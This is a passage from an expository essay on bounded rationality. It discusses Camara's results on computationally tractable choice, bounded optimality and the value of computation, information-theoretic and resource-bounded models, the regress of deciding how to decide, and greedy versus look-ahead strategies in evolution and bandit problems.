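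The entry warns that the analogy is imperfect, since numbers are more clear-cut than the objects of rational choice, and axioms may not be able to capture the standards of human rationality at all. Arithmetic also has a fast method, which children learn at school, that produces exactly the sum the axioms require, whereas many decisions have no fast method that always finds the best option, unless P equals NP. So it is fair to ask whether agents who have to fall short of the standard should still try to resemble agents who meet it.

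### Predicting choices and judging them

This defence is easy to confuse with the claim, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that people behave as if they maximised expected utility. In 1948 Friedman and Savage wrote that this hypothesis should be judged only by whether it predicts decisions accurately enough, not by whether people know the odds or whether psychologists can find any evidence of a calculation.

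Friedman and Joyce both ignore how people reach their decisions, but people's mistakes are evidence only against Friedman's hypothesis. In Allais's problem, for example, many people make a pair of choices that no assignment of utilities fits. Someone who treats expected utility as a standard can say that those people chose badly. Bossaerts and colleagues' objection to "as if" explanations doesn't affect the standard either, because a standard doesn't imply that anyone meets it.

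The two views are still closely related. Joyce wants an observer to be able to represent the agent as maximising expected utility, so an agent who meets this standard also behaves as Friedman predicts. If limited agents can behave this way only by making very poor decisions, Joyce's recommendation would be harmful.

### What use is a standard that nobody can meet?

Yudkowsky's essay quotes the writer David Chapman, who doubts the value of a normative theory that nobody can satisfy even in principle. An agent who learns that the right option is the one with the highest expected utility, but cannot find out which option that is, seems to have learned nothing about what to do.

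Savage noticed that the standard could also make sensible behaviour count as irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry quotes a 1967 draft in which he imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Arithmetic determines the digit, and Savage's theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so the person would have to compute it even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could revise the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox.

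Defenders can reply that an unreachable standard is still useful for ranking procedures. Suppose someone bets on a hundred digits of π, with a prize of $10 for each correct answer and a cost of $50 to compute each digit. Guessing wins about ten prizes, or $100. Computing wins all hundred but costs $5,000, for a net loss of $4,000. Guessing ranks far above computing by average payoff after costs, although the guesser falls short of Savage's theory on every bet.

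A ranking like this doesn't require anyone to know the best possible result. We can compare the left-hand rule with a phone app by measuring the routes each produces in the relevant mazes. Yudkowsky thinks the idea of a maximum is still useful, because thinking about the ideal can suggest where to look for improvements. An engineer who knows why a Carnot engine is efficient will try to stop heat escaping from the combustion chamber. Computer scientists also use the maximum when they prove that a fast algorithm always achieves, say, half of the best possible value. They can prove this without identifying the best option in any particular case.

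Expected utility can be a useful measure of how well a procedure does. But Joyce asks for something stronger, that the agent's preferences fit the axioms. Of two procedures, the one with higher expected utility could still produce choices that no utility function fits.

### An agent with many decisions to make

The economist Modibo Camara (2021) studies this possibility in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. The paper considers an agent who makes many decisions together, such as an investor who trades dozens of assets or a shopper in a supermarket with hundreds of products. For each decision the agent picks one lottery from a short list, and the outcome is a series of numbers, such as the income from each asset. The agent has no overall budget and can combine any option for one decision with any option for another. However, the lotteries can depend on the same events, so two assets may do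 well together, or one may do well when the other does badly.

Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. Under this von Neumann–Morgenstern standard, the agent doesn't have to calculate anything or even care about the function. The choices are tractable if some algorithm could produce them in polynomial time. Camara assumes that the menu lists what each option pays in each event. Camara's agent is given all the relevant probabilities and payoffs, whereas Liu's regulator had trouble working out what a test result meant.

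The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. A hundred decisions with two options each take 200 entries to describe, but they allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. An agent who can consider each decision separately needs to evaluate only the 200 options. Economists call considering decisions separately "narrow choice bracketing".

Tractability in this sense is a property of the agent's choices across all possible menus, because any single menu is easy for an algorithm that has memorised the answer. Camara points out that a fast algorithm can always include a few memorised answers, but that these don't help with the infinitely many other menus.

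### Why caution is hard to compute

Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of their total income, so they are risk-averse and each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. They must buy one share in each of a hundred industries, choosing between a northern firm and a southern one. One of many equally likely events will then occur. In one event, the northern brewery and the northern bakery each pay their shareholders $1, and no other firm pays anything. In another, the southern brewery and the southern bakery do the same. Various other pairs of industries have similar pairs of events.

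If the investor buys both the northern brewery and the northern bakery, they receive $2 in the first event and nothing in the second, for an average utility of √2/2, or about 0.71. If they buy one northern and one southern firm, they receive $1 in either event, for a utility of 1. A risk-neutral investor would not care, since the average is $1 in both cases. The risk-averse investor wants to split as many of these pairs of industries as possible between north and south.

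The investor can't always split every pair. If brewing is paired with baking, baking with milling, and milling with brewing, at least two of the three firms must be in the same region. With a hundred industries, the investor has to divide them into two groups to split as many pairs as possible. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that quickly found the best portfolio for this investor in every menu would also solve the maximum cut problem quickly.

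Camara's own proof covers many more utility functions and uses logical formulas instead of regions. Each decision stands for a variable, its two options stand for "true" and "false", and each event stands for a clause. Camara sets the payoffs so that the best combination of options gives the largest number of clauses that can be true (or false) at the same time. Finding that number is also NP-hard.

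As with the knapsack problem, a fairly good solution is easy to find. The investor could go through the industries one at a time, picking the region that splits the most pairs with industries already considered. This always splits at least half of the pairs, which gives an average utility of at least 0.85, and no portfolio can score above 1.

### Which utility functions are tractable?

Camara's first theorem concerns agents who, like this investor, treat all their decisions alike, so that a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. If P differs from NP, the choices of such an agent can be both rational and tractable only if their utility function has the form

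u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where x₁ is the outcome of the first decision, x₂ the outcome of the second, and so on. A function like this is additively separable. The agent can then maximise the expected value of each term on its own, so their choices are the same as those of someone who brackets narrowly. In the other direction, if the function is additively separable and easy to calculate, an algorithm can quickly find the best combination.

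A function of total income is additively separable only if its graph is a straight line, in which case the investor is risk-neutral. A risk-averse investor therefore has to give something up. They could act as if they were risk-neutral. They could add the square roots of the income from each asset, which is tractable but treats dollars from different assets as different goods. Or they could keep their real objective and make choices that do not fit the axioms.

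Plenty of evidence shows that people bracket narrowly. Camara cites experiments by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which many people considered their gambles one at a time and ended up with a combination plainly worse than another they could have had. Camara's theorem offers one explanation of this behaviour. Others include the way experimenters present the choices and people's attempts at self-control.

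Someone deciding where to live may also need to decide whether to buy petrol, snow boots and swimsuits. The value of each product depends on the city, but once the city is fixed, it does not depend on which other products the person buys. The person can therefore work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. Camara calls procedures of this kind dynamic choice bracketing.

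Camara describes how much interaction between decisions an algorithm can handle by drawing a diagram with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact. The diagram's Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting dots and merging neighbouring ones. It is two for the person choosing a city, however many products there are, because every line leads to the city. For the risk-averse investor, it equals the number of decisions because they all interact.

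Camara proves that an algorithm can find the best combination in polynomial time if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Doubling the number of decisions may then add only a fixed amount to the Hadwiger number. The algorithm may use "advice", information prepared in advance for menus of a given length, such as which decisions interact.

Camara also proved a converse, that no other utility functions are tractable, but the proof assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that allows for advice. The algorithm that an OpenAI model found in October 2026 refutes this version too, because it is fast enough and needs no advice. Some functions just outside Camara's class may therefore be tractable. A weaker limit still holds under the safer assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even with advice. A function is then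 intractable if its Hadwiger number grows as fast as a fixed power of the number of decisions, such as the square root. The result about the risk-averse investor is unaffected, because the first theorem depends only on P differing from NP.

In a 2023 summary, *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers the objection that people aren't computers. The theorems only require that people cannot quickly solve problems that seem fundamentally hard. If somebody could make the investor's choices perfectly, computer scientists could use that person's choices to solve those problems, which would be an important discovery.

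### What shopping data can show

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2011. They asked what an economist could infer from a finite list of purchases that consumers made within a budget. According to Camara, they found that if any utility function fits the data, a tractable one does too.

Some argue that consumers can't be maximising utility because choosing the best basket resembles an NP-hard problem. A good reply is that, although the problem is hard for some utility functions, a record of someone's shopping will never show that they have one of those. An economist can therefore say that a consumer behaves as if they maximised utility without attributing an impossible calculation to them.

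The two results are compatible because Echenique, Golovin and Wierman consider a finite number of observed choices, while Camara considers what the agent would choose from every possible menu. A finite number of choices leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a utility function, but the full set of choices between lotteries determines it up to its zero point and unit. Camara's agents also face risk, whereas the consumers know what they are buying.

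The result about consumers is more useful to Friedman than to Joyce. It means that a tractable utility function can account for a consumer's past purchases, but the function may not measure what the consumer wants, and maximising it may not serve them well in a new situation. This seriously limits its use to someone who wants advice on what to buy.

### Camara's trilemma

Camara's last main theorem is about agents who have their own objective, such as profit or pleasure, but can't maximise its expected value because doing so is intractable. They might settle for a rule that always achieves a reasonable fraction of the best possible value. Camara shows that, for many objectives, no tractable rule that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, as the number of decisions grows. The proof again assumes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even with advice,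 and it needs only the weaker limit on tractable functions. However, some tractable rules that break the axioms can guarantee half of the best possible value.

The square root of total income is one of these objectives. If an agent's choices are tractable and obey the axioms, relatively few of their decisions can interact, so there must be a large group of decisions that don't interact with each other. Camara constructs a menu in which the agent has a real choice only in that group. Suppose the group contains a hundred decisions and there are 102 equally likely events. Each decision offers a solo option, which pays $1 in an event unique to that decision, and a joint option, which pays $1 if either of the last two events occurs.

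The joint option is better when considered by itself, because it is twice as likely to pay. An agent who ignores interactions therefore picks it every time, and receives $100 in two of the events and nothing in the other hundred. The average utility is 2 × 10/102, or about 0.20. The best combination is one joint option and 99 solo options, which pays exactly $1 in 101 of the 102 events, for an average utility of about 0.99. So the agent gets about a fifth of the best value, and with 10,000 decisions would get about 2% of it.

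A greedy rule takes the decisions in order and at each one picks the option that adds the most expected utility to the choices already made, ignoring any income from later decisions. In this menu it picks the joint option first, since two chances of $1 are better than one. For the second decision, a solo option adds a first dollar in a new event, while another joint option adds a second dollar in each of two events. A second dollar adds only 0.41 to the square root, so two of them add 0.83, which is less than the 1 that a first dollar adds. The rule picks the solo option and does the same for the remaining decisions, which produces the best combination.

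The greedy rule isn't always so successful, but Camara proves that it achieves at least half of the best value in every menu, as long as more is never worse and the objective has diminishing returns. The proof extends a result about logical formulas that David Johnson published in 1974. For one simple objective, in which only the largest payoff matters, Camara also describes a rule that makes some choices at random and guarantees about 63% of the best value.

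The greedy rule breaks the axioms because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority. It takes a tiny advantage in the first decision even if this rules out a much larger gain in combination with the second. This violates the continuity axiom, since no continuous utility function gives one decision infinitely more weight than another. Choosing at random also conflicts with the usual definition of rational choice, and the next rule that Camara considers is inconsistent in a different way.

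### Good results and consistent choices

Camara shows that, for objectives like the square root of income, an agent with a tractable rule that obeys the axioms can improve on it by also running the greedy rule and keeping whichever of the two resulting combinations has the higher expected value. This takes little extra time, because the expected value of a given combination is easy to calculate. The new rule is never worse than the old one when the agent can combine options freely, it is sometimes better, and it always achieves at least half of the best value. But it breaks the axioms, since it may choose one combination over another in one menu and reverse that choice in a different menu.

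Yudkowsky may be right that some strategy dominates any agent who breaks the axioms, but here that strategy could be exact maximisation, which no limited agent can carry out. Among the rules that a limited agent can use, one that breaks the axioms dominates every one that obeys them, so a limited agent can be worse off for obeying the axioms as an ideal maximiser would.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the percentages. First, they depend on where the utility scale starts. If the investor's utility were 1 higher in every event, the agent who always picks the joint option would have 1.20 out of a possible 1.99, or 60%, although nothing about their situation would have changed. The percentages are meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, such as no income. The comparison with the improved rule avoids this problem, because changing where the scale starts does not change which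 combination has the higher expected value.

Second, a guarantee has to hold on the worst menu, and an agent may never meet a menu like the one with the joint and solo options. In response, Camara's *Tractable Choice* gives the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and, if it had no answer, choose something else. Camara points out that this procedure is tractable but not rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time, and concludes that the definition of rationality needs to change. A defender of expected utility as a measure can agree, because choosing the best option 99% of the time may well yield high expected utility.

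Joyce could also reply that the axioms apply to preferences and not to choices from enormous menus. The investor may be able to compare any two portfolios by their expected utility, apart from near-ties, and these comparisons can satisfy all the axioms. The investor could use the greedy rule only when there are too many portfolios to compare. Their choices would then be inconsistent, because they would sometimes choose a portfolio when a better one was available, but they would still prefer the better one if somebody pointed it out.

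This seems to me the most plausible way to defend Joyce's view, but it has a price.

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. An observer who saw only this investor's choices from large menus could not represent them as maximising expected utility. If the observer used the axioms to test how well investors decide, an investor who always bought the joint option would pass, and one who used the greedy rule and earned five times as much expected utility could fail.

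## Can the theory choose the program instead of the act?

The investor's greedy rule breaks the axioms, but expected utility favours it if we use the theory to compare rules instead of judging each choice. Some researchers therefore propose applying expected utility to the programs a machine can run. A slow program then scores badly if its answers come too late to use, however good they are.

### The best program for a machine

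The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) call this standard bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They first describe the agent's behavior, apart from its internal workings, as an agent function. This function gives the agent's action at every moment, for every history of observations up to then. It resembles a policy, but it also accounts for the time the agent spends thinking. If an agent spends ten minutes on a chess move, its function specifies doing nothing for ten minutes and then moving.

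At each moment, the machine, or architecture, runs a program for one step, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing. A program l running on a machine M therefore produces an agent function. A function is feasible on M if some program produces it there. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program has to produce each action at the right time, not just eventually.

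Finally, the designer specifies a class of environments, a probability for each, and a utility for everything that might happen in them. The value of a program is its expected utility:

V(l, M) = Σ P(E) × U(what happens when l runs on M in E)

The sum runs over every environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, even if no program can produce it.

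For example, a chess program that searched every continuation to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian point out that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, 2^(2^26), so at least one of them must do best on average against a given population of grandmasters. Bounded optimality is therefore a standard that some program always meets, unlike AIXI's, although nobody knows which chess program meets it.

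The best program depends on the class of environments it may face. If the designer cared about only one decision in one known situation, the best program would print the right answer without computing it. A program needs to compute answers only when it may face many different situations and the designer cannot store an answer for each.

### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine has to deal with the current one by then. Its program is a list of neural networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

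Suppose one network takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of postcodes correctly, while another takes 6 seconds and reads 90% correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The fast network finishes in time for 80% of letters, so on its own it sorts 48% of them correctly. The slow one finishes in time for only 40% and sorts 36% correctly. But if the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, it will have the fast network's answer after 2 seconds and the slow network's after 8. It then sorts

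0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 54%

of the letters correctly, which is better than either network can do alone.

A list of networks has an advantage only because the arrival time is uncertain. With a known deadline, the best program runs only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second, the best program runs only the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

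In a simulation with forty networks and random arrivals, Russell and Subramanian found that the best list did about 7% better than the best single network when roughly six letters arrived per minute. The list needed no extra hardware, and its advantage grew when arrival times varied more. But they assumed a particular relationship between a network's running time and its accuracy. They also proved the list optimal only among lists of those networks, so a completely different program might have done better.

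### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some constant k such that the program, run on a machine k times faster, does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, at every sufficiently high level of environment complexity. Performance at each level is measured in the worst environment. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare the running times of algorithms.

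The weaker standard allows a designer to build one program for many kinds of deadline. The machine runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, until the deadline arrives. If the deadline arrives after t seconds, the first program in the series built for at least t seconds was built for less than 2t seconds, and running the series through that program takes less than 4t seconds. A machine four times faster would therefore finish that program by the deadline.

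A factor of four is small, but a factor of a billion would also satisfy the definition. The standard is useful only if the designer can show that k is reasonably small.

### When is it worth thinking longer?

A different proposal applies expected utility to each step of an agent's thinking. The statistician I. J. Good suggested it in 1968 as a way to control a chess program's search, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it further. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their definition of the value of a computation as the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the utility lost by computing. An agent should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value.

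*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three options. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. The agent knows what option C is worth. It can find out the exact value of A or B, but each one it checks reduces its payoff by 0.2.

Suppose C is worth 1. If the agent evaluates nothing, it can expect 1 from either B or C. If it evaluates B, it will choose B when B is worth 1.75 and C otherwise, for an average of 1.375, or 1.175 after subtracting the cost of the evaluation. The net gain is 0.175, compared with 0.05 for evaluating A. The full value of evaluating B is slightly higher, at 0.2, because if B turns out badly, it is then worth evaluating A as well.

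But if C is worth 0, evaluating B alone cannot improve the choice, because B is the best option even when it is worth 0.25. The agent should evaluate A first. Nothing about A or B has changed, so an agent can't decide what to think about by giving each option a score that ignores the others.

Calculating the full value of a computation means considering all the computations that might follow it. A common shortcut is to assume the agent will stop after one more computation. This can be badly inaccurate, because it often takes more than one computation to change an agent's mind.

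Suppose a game-playing program has a safe move that wins 70% of the time and an unfamiliar move whose winning rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It can simulate games that start with the unfamiliar move. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, the estimated winning rate after s wins in n simulations is (s + 1) / (n + 2). One win raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, which is still below 70%. A single simulation can't change the decision, so a program that looks only one simulation ahead stops before running any, however little compute a simulation takes.

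Two wins in a row would raise the estimate to 75%. This happens with probability 1/3, so being prepared to run two simulations increases the program's chance of winning by an average of about 1.7 percentage points, before costs. Unlimited free simulations would increase it by 4.5 points.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step shortcut never continues when it would be better to stop, so it can err only by stopping too early. As a compromise, they suggest considering any number of further simulations, but of only one option at a time. With 25 options, this did much better than looking one step ahead. They also tested a rougher estimate of the value of simulations in a program that played Go on a small board. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the program's usual method, which chooses simulations as though a simulated loss were a real one.

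These are good results for approximations, but exact calculation rarely helps. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives equations for the best use of computing time and notes that solving them is generally as hard as the original problem. Choosing the computation that reveals the most information seems simpler, but it can be arbitrarily bad. An agent might learn a lot about which of two options is better when they are so close in value that the answer hardly matters.

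### A penalty for departing from the default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the cost of deliberation into the quantity that the agent maximises. Before thinking, the agent would choose each option x with some default probability Q(x). Thinking changes this to P(x). The agent's objective is

Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

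The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent's choices depart from the default, and it is zero if they do not depart. A higher β makes the penalty for departing smaller.

To find the best probabilities, suppose the agent already has them and moves a tiny amount of probability from option y to option x. For each unit of probability moved, the objective gains

U(x) − (1/β) × (log(P(x) / Q(x)) + 1)

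and loses the same expression with y in place of x. Since no change can improve on the best probabilities, the gain and the loss must be equal, so this expression has the same value for every option. It follows that log(P(x) / Q(x)) equals βU(x) plus a constant, and therefore

P(x) = Q(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of Q(x) × exp(βU(x)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent chooses an option with a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(βU).

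For two options with utilities of 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better one is as follows:

| Default probability of the better option | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |

When β is 1 and the default is even, the agent has an expected utility of 0.73 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a net of 0.62. Always choosing the better option would incur a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 the agent would get by keeping the default.

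An agent can follow this rule without calculating Z. It draws an option according to the default probabilities and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. This looks a lot like Simon's satisficing, with some randomness in what counts as good enough.

Ortega and colleagues emphasise that the length of the search depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β is 5, the agent needs at most about 148 draws on average, even with a million options. But a short search can produce a poor choice. If one of the million options is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the default makes them all equally likely, the agent will take a worthless option more than 99.9% of the time.

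The penalty is also a fairly crude measure of effort, because it depends only on how far the probabilities move. For a given β, it is the same whether comparing two options takes a second or a week. Ortega and colleagues assume that β can summarise all the constraints on an agent's thinking. That is convenient, but an engineer who wants to know how long a program will take still has to study the program.

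### Choosing among costly machines

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model an agent who chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program. Each machine has an output and a complexity for every input, and the agent's utility depends on both. Complexity can measure many things, including running time, memory, and even how hard the machine was to think of.

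In one example, someone sees a number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If computation takes no time or effort, the person should always work out the answer. If it takes a lot and they have no computer, they may do better to run a quick test and pass when the answer isn't obvious.

To compare such machines, the agent needs probabilities for facts that arithmetic already determines. To represent what the agent doesn't know about mathematics, Halpern and Pass allow "impossible" states, in which a prime number may count as composite or a slow machine may finish quickly.

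The theory also has to specify when the agent chooses. Suppose the agent needs a machine to determine whether a number is prime. If it picks the machine after seeing the number, the best machine is one that immediately prints the right answer. The agent doesn't know which machine that is, but we can no longer learn much from the example about how to test for primes. If the agent has to choose before seeing the number, it needs a machine that works well on many inputs, as in bounded optimality.

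Their approach can assign a value to advice that standard theory treats as worthless. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of forty binary digits. Someone has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Their chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about $1. If they learn the first twenty digits, they can try every remaining combination and are sure to open it. The usual calculation of the value of information gives zero for those digits because they reveal nothing about the secret, but they are worth nearly $1,000,000 when the theory accounts for the computation needed to open the safe.

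The effort of thinking may also explain some apparent mistakes. If reading each piece of evidence takes effort, a person may sensibly stop once the early evidence is strong enough, and so give too much weight to first impressions. Two people with slightly different starting beliefs can then stop at different points and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some psychologists explain human shortcuts as good uses of limited time and memory, an approach they call resource rationality.

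The danger is that a researcher can explain almost any behaviour by assuming a suitable cost. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) acknowledge that their framework restricts behaviour only when someone specifies the costs. An explanation is therefore much more convincing if the researcher can measure those costs separately, for example by timing how long people take to read.

Another approach is to limit the agent's resources instead of lowering its utility for using them. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe simple machines with a fixed number of memory states that make repeated decisions in a changing world. With enough states, these machines come as close as desired to the best possible average payoff if the world changes rarely enough.

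Representation theorems can also start from preferences among programs. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) consider an agent with preferences among programs such as "if the share price is below $600, buy; otherwise do nothing". They show that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorem derives the states and outcomes, which Savage had assumed.

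The states may differ from those an economist would have chosen. An investor might treat "the shares rise by a fifth" and "the shares rise by 20%" as separate events. Their preferences can then fit expected utility even though rewording the problem changes their choices. This flexibility makes the theorem apply to more people, but fitting expected utility becomes less of an achievement. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this theorem starts with the agent's preferences, so it doesn't help an agent who is still trying to find a good program.

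### Deciding how to decide

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π was an early example of the problem these proposals try to solve. He conceded that some departures from the theory were "inevitable, and some even laudable" (quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics*, 2019). The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the difficulty concerns logical consequence in general, not only the digits of π.

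With a prize of $10 and a cost of $50 per digit, as before, a program that guesses clearly beats one that computes. Halpern and Pass's impossible states also let the bettor assign each digit a probability of one in ten. But this comparison assumes that the bettor already knows what the computation would cost. A bettor who doesn't know must decide whether to estimate the cost, which also takes effort, and then whether that decision is worth thinking about.

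People obviously do stop at some point. According to *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), we need to explain what makes it rational to stop there. Ortega and colleagues argue that subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility only creates another maximisation problem, and the agent has again left out the thinking needed to solve it. They add that the new problem is typically harder than the old one.

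A rough limit on the value of deliberation can sometimes end the regress. Guessing the digit is worth $1 and no amount of thought can make the bet worth more than $10, so the bettor can refuse any deliberation that costs more than $9 without analysing it further. The bettor still doesn't know which cheaper deliberations are worthwhile.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991) gave a more ambitious answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. He continues the regress "transfinitely", through every finite level and then beyond. This produces a single model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of improving its perceptions. The agent has nothing left to deliberate about outside the model, so it must choose the option it perceives as best.

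Lipman's argument answers economists who worry that it is inconsistent to describe a limited agent as choosing optimally. It helps the agent much less, because the agent can't work through infinitely many levels before betting. It also guarantees only that the choice is best as the agent perceives it, and the agent's perceptions may be poor.

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by supposing that the agent doesn't reason about its own effort. It tries to maximise utility until time runs out unexpectedly. An observer can then describe its choice as the best compromise between utility and effort, although the agent never made that comparison. This account is consistent, but it relies again on the "as if" defence, and the agent can't use it to decide when to stop.

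### Is the designer's problem any easier?

For Russell and Subramanian, the designer does the optimising before the first letter arrives, on a different computer if necessary. The letter sorter just runs its networks in order. It doesn't have to represent its utility function, estimate the value of another second of computation or calculate whether that estimate is worth making.

Choosing the program has a large practical advantage when an agent will make many similar decisions. A sorter that handles six letters a minute handles over three million a year, so a small improvement per letter can justify a long search for a better program. This argument doesn't apply to a decision the agent will make only once.

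The designer can also measure things that the agent would have to predict. Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who learns the networks and their accuracies from examples. If each network is within 1 percentage point of the best one with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 1 point of the truth, the finished program will be within 3 points of the bounded-optimal one. The examples have to resemble the letters that the sorter will handle, but the designer doesn't need to know exactly how each network reads a postcode.

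However, finding the best program is not generally easier than finding the best act. The sorter is manageable because its programs are only lists of existing networks. The designer can ignore any list in which a less accurate network follows a more accurate one, and build the best list from shorter ones. For some common patterns of arrival times, the work then grows only as the square or cube of the number of networks. But Russell and Subramanian report John Binder's result that, for arbitrary patterns, any method that can only look up the probability of each arrival time may need exponentially many look-ups. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

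The regress also reappears, because the designer has to decide how long to search. Halpern and Pass don't count the effort of finding the best machine against their agents' utility. They consider this appropriate when people already know, from experience or theory, how every machine behaves on the relevant inputs. People may know this for a familiar game, but they clearly don't for chess programs.

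A designer can improve on the present program without solving the whole problem, because they can compare two programs by running both. Developers who train learning systems also search this way, without expecting to find the best program. Expected utility is useful here because it combines speed, accuracy and the seriousness of errors into one score. But the designer has to choose the utilities and the test environments, and a program can do well on the tests while having a serious flaw. Suppose a fault costs $1,000,000 but occurs only once in a million runs. It lowers the program's value by $1 per run, yet a test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it.

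## What does an agent lose by always taking the best next step?

Greedy rules are among the programs that need the least computation, because they avoid the long searches that make planning slow. But the greedy house seller earned much less on average than the one who planned ahead.

### Natural selection and deliberate choice

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Jon Elster describes natural selection as a "locally maximizing machine". Random mutations make small changes to an organism, and a mutation spreads if the first organism to carry it leaves more descendants than the others do. Each change affects which further mutations would be beneficial. The population may eventually reach a local maximum, where every available mutation would be harmful, and it stays there even if much better designs exist.

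An agent that always takes the best next step lacks two abilities. One is the ability to wait, which means passing up an improvement now to make a bigger one later. Suppose a protein has three possible forms, A, B and C, each better than the last. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but no single mutation can turn B into C. If the mutation to B happens first, it spreads, and the population can no longer get to C in one step.

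The machine also can't use what Elster calls indirect strategies, which accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose instead that B is worse than A, C is better than both, and the only route from A to C goes through B. Organisms with form B leave fewer descendants than those with form A, so the population stays at A.

People can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and they can turn down one option and wait for a better one. An investor does the first by giving up some consumption now to have more later. The house seller who planned ahead did the second by refusing $200,000 on the first day. Elster's political and economic examples include patents, which slow the spread of inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread.

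Elster argues that evolution needs a special explanation when it reaches a global maximum, whereas deliberate choice needs one when it fails to. He allows that people can miss the best option and that evolution can find it, for example when a changing environment happens to carry a population past an obstacle. Elster also thinks that natural selection produced the human ability to plan, so a process that accepts only immediate improvements can still produce agents that look ahead.

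### An option that nobody has tried

The value of looking ahead is easy to calculate in a small bandit problem. In these problems, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. Suppose there are ten rounds and two options. The first always pays 0.5. There is a 0.4 probability that the second always pays 1; otherwise it always pays nothing, so the agent can find out which by trying it once.

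The second option has an expected payoff of 0.4, so a greedy rule picks the first. This teaches the agent nothing about the second option, so the comparison is the same in every round, and the agent earns 5 in total. If the agent tries the second option once and then uses whichever is better, it earns

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 6.7

on average. The greedy agent has the right probabilities and correctly picks the option with the higher expected payoff in each round, but it ignores the value of what it could learn.

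Trying the second option costs 0.1 on average in the first round. In every later round it gains 0.2 on average, because there is a 0.4 chance that the agent can now earn an extra 0.5. With n rounds, the net gain from trying it first is therefore

0.2 × (n − 1) − 0.1

With one round, the gain from trying the second option is −0.1, so the greedy rule is right. The gain rises to 0.1 with two rounds and 19.7 with a hundred.

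Researchers often measure such losses as regret, which is how much less an agent earned than it would have from the best fixed option in hindsight. The greedy agent's average regret grows by 0.2 every round, while the agent that tries the second option has an average regret of 0.3 however long the game is.

As with the two house sellers, expected utility theory can recommend either behaviour, depending on what the agent wants to maximise. Once someone decides how many rounds count, the theory determines how much trying an option is worth, without an extra principle favouring curiosity.

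### Betting everything on a biased coin

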